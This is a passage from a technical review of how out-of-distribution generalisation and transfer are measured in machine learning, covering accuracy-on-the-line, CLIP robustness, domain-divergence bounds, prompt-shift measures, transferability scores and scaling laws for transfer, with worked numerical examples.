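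Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on two classes of data that form round clouds in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. In such a space, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a linear classifier relies on, so this movement hardly affects the classifier. On the probit scale, accuracy on the shifted data plotted against in-distribution accuracy then follows a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy should score about 82% on the shifted data. The argument fails if the classifier was trained on extra data that carried information about the shift, and its accuracy can then rise above the line.

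Real data also produced exceptions to the linear trend. Camelyon17-WILDS tests tumour classifiers on tissue images from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Effective robustness has no clear meaning here because there is no reliable line to give a predicted accuracy to subtract.

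The line can even slope downwards. If cows usually stand on grass in the training data and on sand in the test data, a model that relies more on the background will score higher in-distribution and lower on the test data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a downward slope in Camelyon17. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. For nearly all ten networks, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on data from the new hospital. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns, to varying degrees.

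Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks on one chart and kept only the versions with the longest retraining, the downward slopes disappeared. Many research teams also choose their final model by in-distribution accuracy, which can discard the most robust versions before anyone tests them on shifted data. Teney and colleagues could not say how common such cases are. They suggest that small shifts tend to give a rising line and larger ones may give no line or a falling one, but predicting the pattern would require a measure of the distance between datasets.

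Work from 2025 and 2026 strengthens these objections. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a rising line often results from averaging over very different test examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test data for coherent subsets where the line fails. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that for chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, while the average still looked good. A search for failures is likely to find some, so this result does not show how often the line fails in general, but 75% of patients is too large a share to dismiss as a few odd cases.

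*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the related criticism that tests showing the line often leave out the changes in shortcuts that would harm performance. The many good fits may therefore reflect researchers' choice of tests as much as how models respond to shift.

In-distribution accuracy can also be a poor guide to transfer. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer set of weights for each of 20 ImageNet network designs. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some designs the older ones did better on new classes. Two measurements of how each network arranges ImageNet images internally predicted these cases better than accuracy did. Chou and colleagues call the result out-of-distribution generalisation, but it is closer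 to transfer because such tests usually train a new final layer on the new classes.

### CLIP and its training data

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* showed that CLIP lay far above the ImageNet line. CLIP lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12, and it also lost much less than they did on several other shifts.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the training objective, which matches images with their captions.

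One experiment tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, using the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. One group of models was trained on the images with this text, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on shifted data was roughly the same for both groups, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

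They then used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the images whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class, using that class as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

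The other possible causes didn't explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Earlier experiments had shown that more data from the same source moved models along the line. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's stayed near the line. Some changes to the prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the predictions had the same effect.

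Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later trained CLIP on natural images only, and their results fit this conclusion. CLIP's rise above the line is therefore good evidence that a model trained on varied data can handle many kinds of picture, but weaker evidence that it can handle kinds missing from its training data.

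### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that the models being compared share an in-distribution test. ImageNet is in-distribution for an ImageNet classifier, but not for a model trained on web images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a test that does not match its training data, which lowers the prediction for its shifted accuracy and makes it look more robust.

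Their repair uses both tests. If x is accuracy on the first and y is accuracy on the second, the prediction becomes:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

This fits a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's distance above it. Shi and colleagues also applied this method to CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The models' average effective robustness across four shifted tests fell from 6.0 points to zero.

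The plane was fitted partly to these models, so it would tend to pass close to them. A stricter check used CLIP models that Shi and colleagues had downloaded and left out of the fit. For those trained on LAION, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on a test of paintings, toys and other renditions.

CLIP recognises as many sketches after the repair as before, so its broad training still benefits someone who needs a model for sketches. But most of its advantage can now be predicted from its accuracy on web images. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that CLIP has no special robustness, while Fang and colleagues call the same advantage robustness and attribute it to the training data. Effective robustness depends on the in-distribution test and the baseline models, so anyone citing it should name both.

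The repair also requires researchers to know what every model was trained on, and it assumes that the two in-distribution tests are more similar to each other than either is to the shifted test.

### The same pattern in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar relation in language models, using more than 6,000 saved versions from different points in training. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, where a lower loss means that the model gave those answers a higher probability. The relation usually followed a curve:

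L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Each E is the lowest loss that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size or the optimiser settings had little or no effect, and even replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, made little difference. The CLIP experiments also showed the importance of training data.

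However, the models the researchers trained themselves had only about 420 million weights. A regular fall in loss also does not guarantee correct answers. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, although its loss followed the curve closely. The experiment had no matched pairs of in-distribution and shifted tests, so it did not measure effective robustness directly.

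Outside researchers cannot confirm that any test is in-distribution for a commercial language model with unpublished training data. They can still report how much its score drops between two versions of a test, such as well-known mathematics problems and rewritten ones. But without suitable baseline models, they cannot tell how much of that drop to expect from any model with the same original score.

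## Measuring how far a test lies from the training data

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how different the test data were from the training data. Suppose one reading system loses 10 points when it moves from American to British newspapers, and another loses 10 points when it moves from American newspapers to court judgments. The second system has probably generalised better, because court judgments are less like American newspapers than British newspapers are. The template for a testable claim therefore includes the distance, d, which is harder to measure than the drop.

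### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known theoretical treatment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers. It learns from data in a source domain S and then faces the same task in a target domain T. Apart from a correction for sample size, their bound on its error is

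ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on target and source data.
- d(S, T) is a divergence between the two sets of inputs, and ignores their labels. Take any two classifiers of the same type as h and note how often they disagree with each other on S and on T. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce, so it runs from 0 to 2.
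- λ is the combined error, on both domains, of the single classifier that does best on the two together. If λ is large, no classifier of this type handles both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good one for the target. Concept shift enters the bound here.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these limits gives the bound.

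Checking every pair of classifiers is impossible, so researchers estimate the divergence with a different task. They mix inputs from both domains, label each one by where it came from, and train a classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error rate is e, the estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has e = 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. One that never makes a mistake gives 2.

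For example, suppose a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews gets 10% of new book reviews wrong. A second classifier, trained to tell book reviews from kitchenware reviews, gets 20% wrong, so d is 2(1 − 0.4) = 1.2. If λ is 0.05, the sentiment classifier's error on kitchenware reviews is at most 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.75. This bound is useless, because tossing a coin would give an error of 0.5. For the bound to fall below 0.5, the second classifier would have to get about a third of the reviews wrong.

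Ben-David and colleagues had the same difficulty with real Amazon reviews. With clothing reviews as the target and books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above one half. The estimate was still useful for ranking sources, because training on more distant product types led to more errors on clothing reviews.

### Why the bound cannot compare networks

The bound is even looser for neural networks. A flexible network can usually tell two datasets apart by some difference, such as the camera or the page layout, even if that difference has nothing to do with the task. Then e is close to 0, and the distance term alone is close to 1, an error rate of 100%. Also, d and λ depend on the whole family of classifiers, so two networks of the same design with the same source error get the same bound, even if one performs far better on the new data.

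*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published bounds of this kind and reports that none of the original papers computed its whole bound. Many contain a term like λ, which nobody can estimate without labelled target data. In others, the allowance for sample size grows with the number of weights. Breitholtz and Johansson adapted four of the more promising ones and tested them on handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to favour the bounds. All four allowed an error above 100%. Some became tight after the researchers set aside part of the training data to give the analysis a better starting point, so useful guarantees are possible, but only with strong assumptions about the shift.

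Bounding the error of one particular network, rather than a whole family, gives a tighter result. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a "critic", a simple classifier that agrees with the network as much as possible on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. If the network's source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, the bound on target error is 5 + (30 − 3) = 32%, plus an allowance for sample size. The bound assumes that the network's error increases from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does.

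That assumption nearly always held on eleven image datasets. For networks trained in ordinary ways, the true error stayed within the bound in 99% of cases, and the two differed by 15 points on average. One of the best existing estimators was 7 points off on average, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg's method was less reliable for networks trained to make the two domains look alike, because such training also makes it hard to find a critic that disagrees. Their bound is useful for deciding whether to deploy a network, but it depends on the network as well as the two datasets, so it can't serve as the distance between the datasets.

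### Measures for text

For text, researchers often do without a guarantee and compute how different two collections look. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, use four measures that need no labels:

- *Perplexity* is how surprising a language model finds the new text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.
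- *BLEU*, a score from machine translation, measures word overlap. It counts how many sequences of one to four words in one collection also appear in the other, with a penalty for differences in length.
- *MAUVE* converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar embeddings. It then compares how often texts from each collection fall into each group. A score near 1 means that the collections are nearly alike, and a score near 0 means that they are far apart.
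- The *Δ-score* also uses embeddings. It is the probability that a random new text is more typical of the training collection than a random text from that collection is. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and lower scores mean more.

Word overlap, embedding distance and perplexity can disagree about how far a test lies from the training data. "How do I fix a leaking tap?" and "My faucet drips, what now?" have no words in common, so word overlap puts them far apart, while a good embedding puts them close together. Perplexity depends on all the data the model was trained on, so a model pretrained on most of the web may have low perplexity on most text, even prompts unlike those in its fine-tuning data.

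### Prompts from other months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum tested these measures with a framework called LENS. They built 192 pairs of training and test sets from the English prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In 64 pairs, the test prompts came from a later period than the training prompts. In 56, they came from a different group of users, defined by when they started using the service and how much they used it. In the other 72, they came from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of California.

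For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same base model. They trained one on the training set and the other, the "oracle", on different prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which copy gave the better answer to each of 100 test prompts. The researchers repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion weights. In the table, the last row compares random samples of all the English prompts, and the last three columns show how the copy trained on the training set did against the oracle.

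| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different users | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary is the share of comparisons lost, averaged over the three kinds of shift. It is not a fall in accuracy, and it doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42%, so the 44% for later periods is only a small disadvantage. It may be small partly because the oracle's training prompts in the comparisons over time covered all the earlier months as well as the test month, so the two copies had learned from overlapping periods.

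Within one kind of shift, models generally did worse as the test data got farther from the training data. The longer the time between training and test prompts, the lower the MAUVE score and the more often the model lost. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of shift. Models lost about twice as often on prompts from different users as on prompts from later periods, even though the different users' prompts were closer to the training data by MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU. Similarly, the model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of the time, although the MAUVE score between the two sets was 0.54, the same as the average for later periods.

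Perplexity was of little use here. Its values were close to those for random samples, and the values for different users were slightly lower, which would mean less shift than chance produces. The very low MAUVE score for places may partly reflect differences in language rather than in what people asked, because one of the prompts that Seegmiller and Preum chose to represent Paris was in French, although they had filtered the data for English.

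### Distance by construction

Researchers can also choose the distance in advance by building tests from a known example and changing one thing at a time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Generalization Spectrum* with 64 "seed" problems from programming contests, where a solution either passes every test case or fails. They made four more tests from these seeds, each sharing less with the original problems than the last.

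They then taught a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from the seeds in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate reference solutions. Reinforcement learning rewarded it whenever its own solution passed the tests. One-shot prompting gave it the solved seed as a worked example. Training for longer tends to improve both memory and transfer, so Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the two trained models that solved about 60% of the original seeds. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

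| Test | Text similarity to seed | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0: the seed itself, in Python | – | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| D1: the same problem, in C++ | 1.00 | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| D2: the same task, with a new story | 0.51 | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| D3: a different problem of the same type | 0.37 | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
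| D4: a recent problem with no chosen link | 0.35 | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat the untrained model by 17 points when the test was in C++ and by 2 points when it had a new story, but did worse than the untrained model on different problems of the same type. The worked example was the best method when the test was a version of the seed and the worst when it was a different problem. Someone who tested only at D2 would therefore rank the three methods differently from someone who tested only at D4.

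Building the tests this way also helped explain the failures. In C++, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model had apparently copied patterns specific to Python. When a problem was given a new story, it often went back to choosing the wrong algorithm, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the wording of the seeds. A measure of text similarity would have missed the change of programming language, because the problem statement was identical.

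The levels rank problems by distance, but the steps between them may not be the same size. Even the ranking is imperfect, since reinforcement learning gained 13 points at D4 and only 9 at D3, although with 64 problems at each level that difference could be chance. Its advantage on distant problems is also uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues used 256 seeds, or a different model, the methods scored about the same as each other at D3 and D4. The levels also measure distance from the seeds, not from the model's pretraining data, which may contain many problems like those at D4.

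### Difficulty as missing information

A test can also be difficult because the training data leave too many possible answers open. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a very broad set of possible input-output rules and keep those that fit the training data. Most of these will do badly on new data. The measure is the information needed to pick out the ones that do well:

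difficulty = −log P(test error ≤ ε, given that the rule fits the training data)

If one in 1,024 of the rules that fit the training data also reaches the desired test error ε, the difficulty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If about one in a million does, it is 20 bits. That information must come from outside the training data, such as from the design of the network or the way it learns. For image classifiers, it might be the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture.

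Distance enters through an upper bound on the difficulty:

difficulty ≤ −log P(distance from θ to θ* ≤ ε / (L · W), given that θ fits the training data)

Here θ is a candidate rule and θ* the true one. W is the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, the average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. L combines two constants that measure how sensitive the loss and the rules are to small changes. If W doubles, a rule has to be twice as close to the true one to count, so fewer rules qualify and the bound goes up.

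Boopathy and colleagues estimated that ImageNet requires more of this extra information than CIFAR-10, which requires more than MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also estimated that learning new classes of simple images from a few examples requires more than ordinary classification of complex images. The estimate rises exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs can vary, but more slowly with the amount of detail in each.

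These figures are rough, and Boopathy and colleagues aimed to capture trends rather than exact values. For image classification, the estimate assumes that the training examples are a random sample from the test distribution, so W reflects only the gaps that a finite sample leaves. The ordering therefore concerns in-distribution generalisation rather than distribution shift in the usual sense. In principle, the definition also covers shifted data and doesn't depend on any particular network, but the number of bits still depends on which broad set of rules someone chooses.

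### Predicting transfer before training

If distance affected transfer in a simple way, it should predict how much training on one task helps with another. Measuring this directly means training on the first task and recording the gain on the second, which takes a lot of compute. *Transferability scores* are meant to predict the gain without that training.

One of them is LEEP, short for Log Expected Empirical Prediction, which Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, introduced for classifiers. Take the network trained on cats and dogs, with photographs of wolves and foxes as the target task. The calculation has three steps:

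1. Run the network on the target photographs and record the probabilities it gives to its old labels. Suppose half the photographs show wolves, and the network gives each wolf 90% "dog" and 10% "cat". It gives each fox 30% "dog" and 70% "cat".
2. Work out what each old label indicates about the new ones. "Dog" receives 0.45 of the total probability from wolves and 0.15 from foxes, so it indicates a wolf with probability 0.45/0.60 = 75%. "Cat" receives 0.05 from wolves and 0.35 from foxes, so it indicates a wolf with probability 12.5%.
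3. Use these figures to predict the new labels, and average the log of the probability given to the right answer. For a wolf, that probability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.69. For a fox, it also comes to 0.69. The LEEP score is ln(0.69), or about −0.37.

A perfect score is 0. If the old labels had no relation to the new ones, the score would be ln(0.5), or about −0.69. This network should therefore help with the new task, although it was never trained to distinguish wolves from foxes.

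Nguyen and colleagues argue that a transferability score should depend on direction, because transferring from a hard task to an easy one is different from the reverse. The Ben-David divergence is the same in both directions. However, LEEP uses the same target examples both to estimate how the old labels relate to the new ones and to score the predictions. *PACTran* (2022) points out that this makes LEEP behave more like training error than like error on new data.

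Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, compared 23 such metrics, including several distances between datasets, in over 42,000 experiments on 16 image datasets. They checked each metric against two results. One was the final accuracy of the pretrained network on the target task. The other was the relative gain from pretraining:

relative gain = (accuracy with pretraining − accuracy without it) / accuracy with pretraining

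For the wolves and foxes, accuracy was 88% with the earlier training and 70% without it, so the relative gain is 18/88, or about 20%.

No existing metric did well in every setting. When both the images and the task changed, distances between datasets predicted the gain from pretraining fairly well, and larger distances went with smaller gains. But their predictions of final accuracy correlated negatively with the actual values. This makes sense, because an easy target task can have high accuracy however far it is from the source. LogME, which estimates how well a network's internal features explain the target labels, was among the best predictors of accuracy when only the kind of image changed, but failed when only the number of classes changed. When only the network design varied, LEEP correlated negatively with the gain from pretraining on 11 of 12 target datasets.

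A much simpler method, k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), did better. Sorkhei and colleagues passed the labelled target images through the pretrained network and split them 80 to 20. They then predicted the label of each image in the smaller part by a vote among the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar internal features. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, and to predict the gain they compared it with the score of a network with random weights. This was the only method whose average correlation with the results stayed positive in every type of experiment.

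The score probably works because it is a trial run of the target task that takes little compute. This makes it practical for choosing a pretrained image classifier, but the score depends on the network, the target labels and the difficulty of the task as well as on any distance between the datasets. The experiments don't show whether it would work for language models that write long answers.

### Whether distance has a common unit

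There is currently no common unit of distance, so we cannot convert a divergence of 1.2 into a MAUVE score, a level on the Generalization Spectrum or a number of bits. LENS shows that even a single measure can correspond to very different losses when the kind of shift changes.

Distance can also depend on the learner. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, measured the divergence between financial news and biomedical abstracts for a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. With the original 3 million features, the divergence was 1.80 out of a possible 2, so a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart about 95% of the time. With 200 features chosen to behave similarly in both, the divergence was 0.21, although the texts were the same, and the program's error on biomedical text fell from 25% to 22%.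 But a small divergence doesn't guarantee good performance. With 200 random combinations of the original features, the divergence was almost the same, at 0.22, but the error was 56% because the combinations had lost much of the information the program needed.

The same thing happens with language models. LENS used each model's own embeddings. For the same pairs of earlier and later prompts, the average Δ-score was 0.50 (no shift) with Llama 3 8B and 0.40 with Qwen2.5 14B. In image classification, *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) measures how much the patterns behind a network's decisions change on new data. These patterns hardly changed on STL-10, a separate collection of images with similar content, even though the data were out-of-distribution.

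A distance can still make a claim more precise if the claim names the measure, the features or model used to compute it, and the distance between two random samples of the training data, which is the value to expect when there is no shift. The safest use of a distance is to rank tests of the same kind, such as prompts from one, three and six months after the training data. To compare two systems, researchers should give them the same tests and either measure the distance with features from neither system or report it separately for each.

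## Measuring what training on one task is worth on another

A distance between two datasets can suggest which source task is likely to help. Researchers measure how much it helps by comparing training on the target task with and without earlier training on the source task. In the wolves-and-foxes example, this comparison was made at only one adaptation budget, 200 photographs. Researchers can compare the two cases at every budget by plotting a learning curve for each, which shows how performance on the target task changes as training on it continues.

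### Comparing learning curves

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, reviewed ways to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards such as points in a game. Their main measures are:

- *Head start* is the difference in performance before any training on the target task. Taylor and Stone call it the jumpstart.
- *Final gain* is the difference after both learners have stopped improving.
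- *Time to threshold* is the amount of target training a learner needs to reach a chosen score. The benefit of transfer is the time saved.
- *Transfer ratio* compares the total reward over the whole of training, which is the area under each curve:

r = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer

These measures can give conflicting results for the same two learners. Suppose an agent has learned ordinary Breakout and now trains on the version with a wall in the middle of the screen. A new agent of the same design trains only on the version with the wall. The table gives invented scores, in average points per game. Neither agent's score changes after 500 games.

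| Games on the new version | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier training | 20 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Without it | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 55 |

The head start is 20 points, but the final gain is −13 points, so the earlier training did lasting harm. If the threshold is 30 points, the earlier training saves about 133 games. At 40 points it saves no games, and at 45 points the agent with earlier training never reaches the threshold.

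The transfer ratio depends on when the experiment stops. Over 500 games the areas are 17,900 and 15,250, so r is 0.17. Over the first 200 games r is 1.58, and over 1,000 games it is −0.09. Someone could report from the same two agents that the earlier training more than doubled the reward or that it reduced the reward by 9%.

The ratio also depends on where the scoring scale starts. If the game gave every player 10 extra points, both agents would play as before, but the ratio over 500 games would fall from 0.17 to 0.13. The head start and the final gain would stay the same, because each is a difference between two scores and the extra points cancel.

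None of these figures includes the games used for source training. If the agent needed 400 games to learn ordinary Breakout, it reached 30 points after 500 games in total, while the fresh agent needed about 233. Someone who already has the trained agent can ignore those 400 games, but someone who trains it only to prepare for the second task has to count them.

Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together. They also consider comparing a program's transfer with people's transfer on the same tasks, but warn that this comparison would be easy to manipulate. If people are already good at the target task, practice on another task can hardly improve their scores. A program that starts badly and gains a little would then seem to transfer better than people do, even if it still performed far worse.

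### Effective data transferred

Points in one game do not convert into points in another, and none of Taylor and Stone's measures suits comparisons between different domains. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used data as the unit instead and measured *effective data transferred*, the target data that pretraining saves. Their main source was English text, and their target was code in the programming language Python. The measurement has four steps:

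1. Train networks of different sizes from scratch on different amounts of Python, and record each network's loss on held-out Python.
2. Pretrain networks of the same sizes on text, fine-tune them on an amount D_F of Python, and record their loss on the same held-out code.
3. Find how much Python a network of the same size needs to reach that loss from scratch. This is the total effective data, D_E.
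4. Subtract the Python that the pretrained network received: D_T = D_E − D_F.

When Python was scarce, the results followed a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Data are in characters, and N is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the constants for two kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
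|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in languages other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a network with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the network received. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for the same case. A twofold error is modest for a formula fitted to networks whose sizes ranged over four orders of magnitude, but it means single predictions are only approximate.

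With ten times as much Python for fine-tuning, D_T rises to about 215 million characters, but the multiple falls to 72. Anyone claiming that pretraining is worth hundreds of times the fine-tuning data therefore needs to state how much fine-tuning data was used. Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4, about as much as using a hundred times as much Python would.

The exponent α can measure the distance between tasks, with smaller values for closer ones. Unlike the Ben-David divergence, it can depend on direction, so its value could differ between text to Python and Python to text. Adding other programming languages to the pretraining data nearly halved α and, in the example with 40 million weights, raised D_T from 142 million to about 546 million characters. The exponent β stayed the same, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that it depends only on the network design and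 the target, though two pretraining mixtures and one target are weak evidence for that.

Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python already present in the text. Before fine-tuning, the larger networks did about as well on Python as networks trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers mixed that much extra Python into the pretraining data. If stray code had explained all of the transfer, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the benefit came from text.

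Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a network the size of GPT-3. If the network were fine-tuned on a single character of Python, pretraining on text would be worth about 370 million characters of Python. Fine-tuning on 300 characters would multiply that value by 2.8. This would fit the finding that a few examples in a prompt raise GPT-3's scores, but they call the calculation speculative because it goes far beyond the sizes they tested and treats examples in a prompt as fine-tuning data.

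The power law has no term for the amount of pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different law that has one, and loosely defines the *transfer gap* as the greatest benefit that unlimited pretraining could give. If the gap between the two tasks is large, collecting more target data may be worth more than further pretraining.

### When pretraining hurts

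The formula applies only while the fine-tuning data are at most 10% of what a network of that size can use, which Hernandez and colleagues define as the amount needed to come within 1% of the performance that unlimited Python data would give.

Beyond that range, pretraining could hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, networks with a million weights performed better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained networks did not catch up even when given 10 or 100 times as much Python as they could use, and their effective data transferred was negative. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. Pretraining seems to leave the weights in a state from which further training cannot fully move them.

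Better training settings might have prevented the problem. The researchers used settings chosen for training on text from scratch and made only a few attempts to tune them for fine-tuning. They also did not know whether large networks would behave the same way. The result still shows that whether transfer helps or hurts can depend on the budget, as it did for the two Breakout agents.

### Transfer matrices

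Measuring effective data transferred takes many training runs for each pair of tasks. A *transfer matrix* covers more pairs in less detail. It has a row for each source task and a column for each target task, and each cell gives the gain on the target from training on the source.

A small experiment measured transfer between eight tasks in two OpenAI language models, Babbage and the larger Davinci. Five tasks were mathematical, including addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and three were trivia-style multiple-choice questions about science, faith and translation. For each of the 64 source-target pairs, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 examples of the source task and then on 10 examples of the target task. They compared its target score with that of the same model fine-tuned on only the 10 target examples. One cell of the resulting matrix, for example, shows how much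 training on 200 addition problems before 10 subtraction problems improved a model's subtraction score. Both models were already pretrained, so the matrix measures what the 200 examples added to pretraining.

The tasks fell into three groups (mathematics, trivia and translation), with more transfer within groups than between them. Transfer was also asymmetric. In both models, fine-tuning on addition helped subtraction much more than the reverse. Fine-tuning on almost anything improved scores on faith questions, which suggests that part of the benefit came from practice in giving answers in the expected form.

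One proposal was to measure how similar two tasks are by taking the geometric mean of the matrix's gains in the two directions. This does not work if one of the gains is negative. In both models, training on translation helped with faith questions, but training on faith questions either had no effect on translation or made it worse.

The researchers concluded that the ability to generalise improves more slowly with size than particular skills do, because source training added fewer percentage points to Davinci's scores than to Babbage's. A reader objected that Davinci probably did well on most of the tasks before the source training, and that a score cannot rise above 100%. This is a *ceiling effect*. Invented scores show how it could produce the result:

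| | Babbage | Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 target examples only | 20% | 85% |
| After 200 source examples as well | 50% | 95% |
| Gain in percentage points | 30 | 10 |
| Share of the remaining mistakes removed | 38% | 67% |
| Gain on the logit scale | 1.39 | 1.21 |

Davinci could have gained at most 15 points here, however well it transferred. Babbage transfers better when measured in percentage points, Davinci when measured by the share of mistakes removed, and the two are close on the logit scale. The conclusion about which transfers better would depend mostly on the choice of scale.

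The same reader pointed out that larger models often learn more from the same number of examples. Davinci may have learned so much from the 10 target examples that the 200 source examples had less to add. If so, the smaller gain would not show that Davinci is worse at applying what it learned. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Davinci gained fewer points, but leaves open whether larger models transfer less.

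A better test would use target tasks on which both models initially score near the middle of the scale. Another reader suggested invented arithmetic, such as a symbol that means "add three before dividing by the following number", which could not have appeared in either model's pretraining data. But if the task is too hard, both models may score close to zero whatever they have learned. This *floor effect* can hide transfer, as a ceiling effect can.

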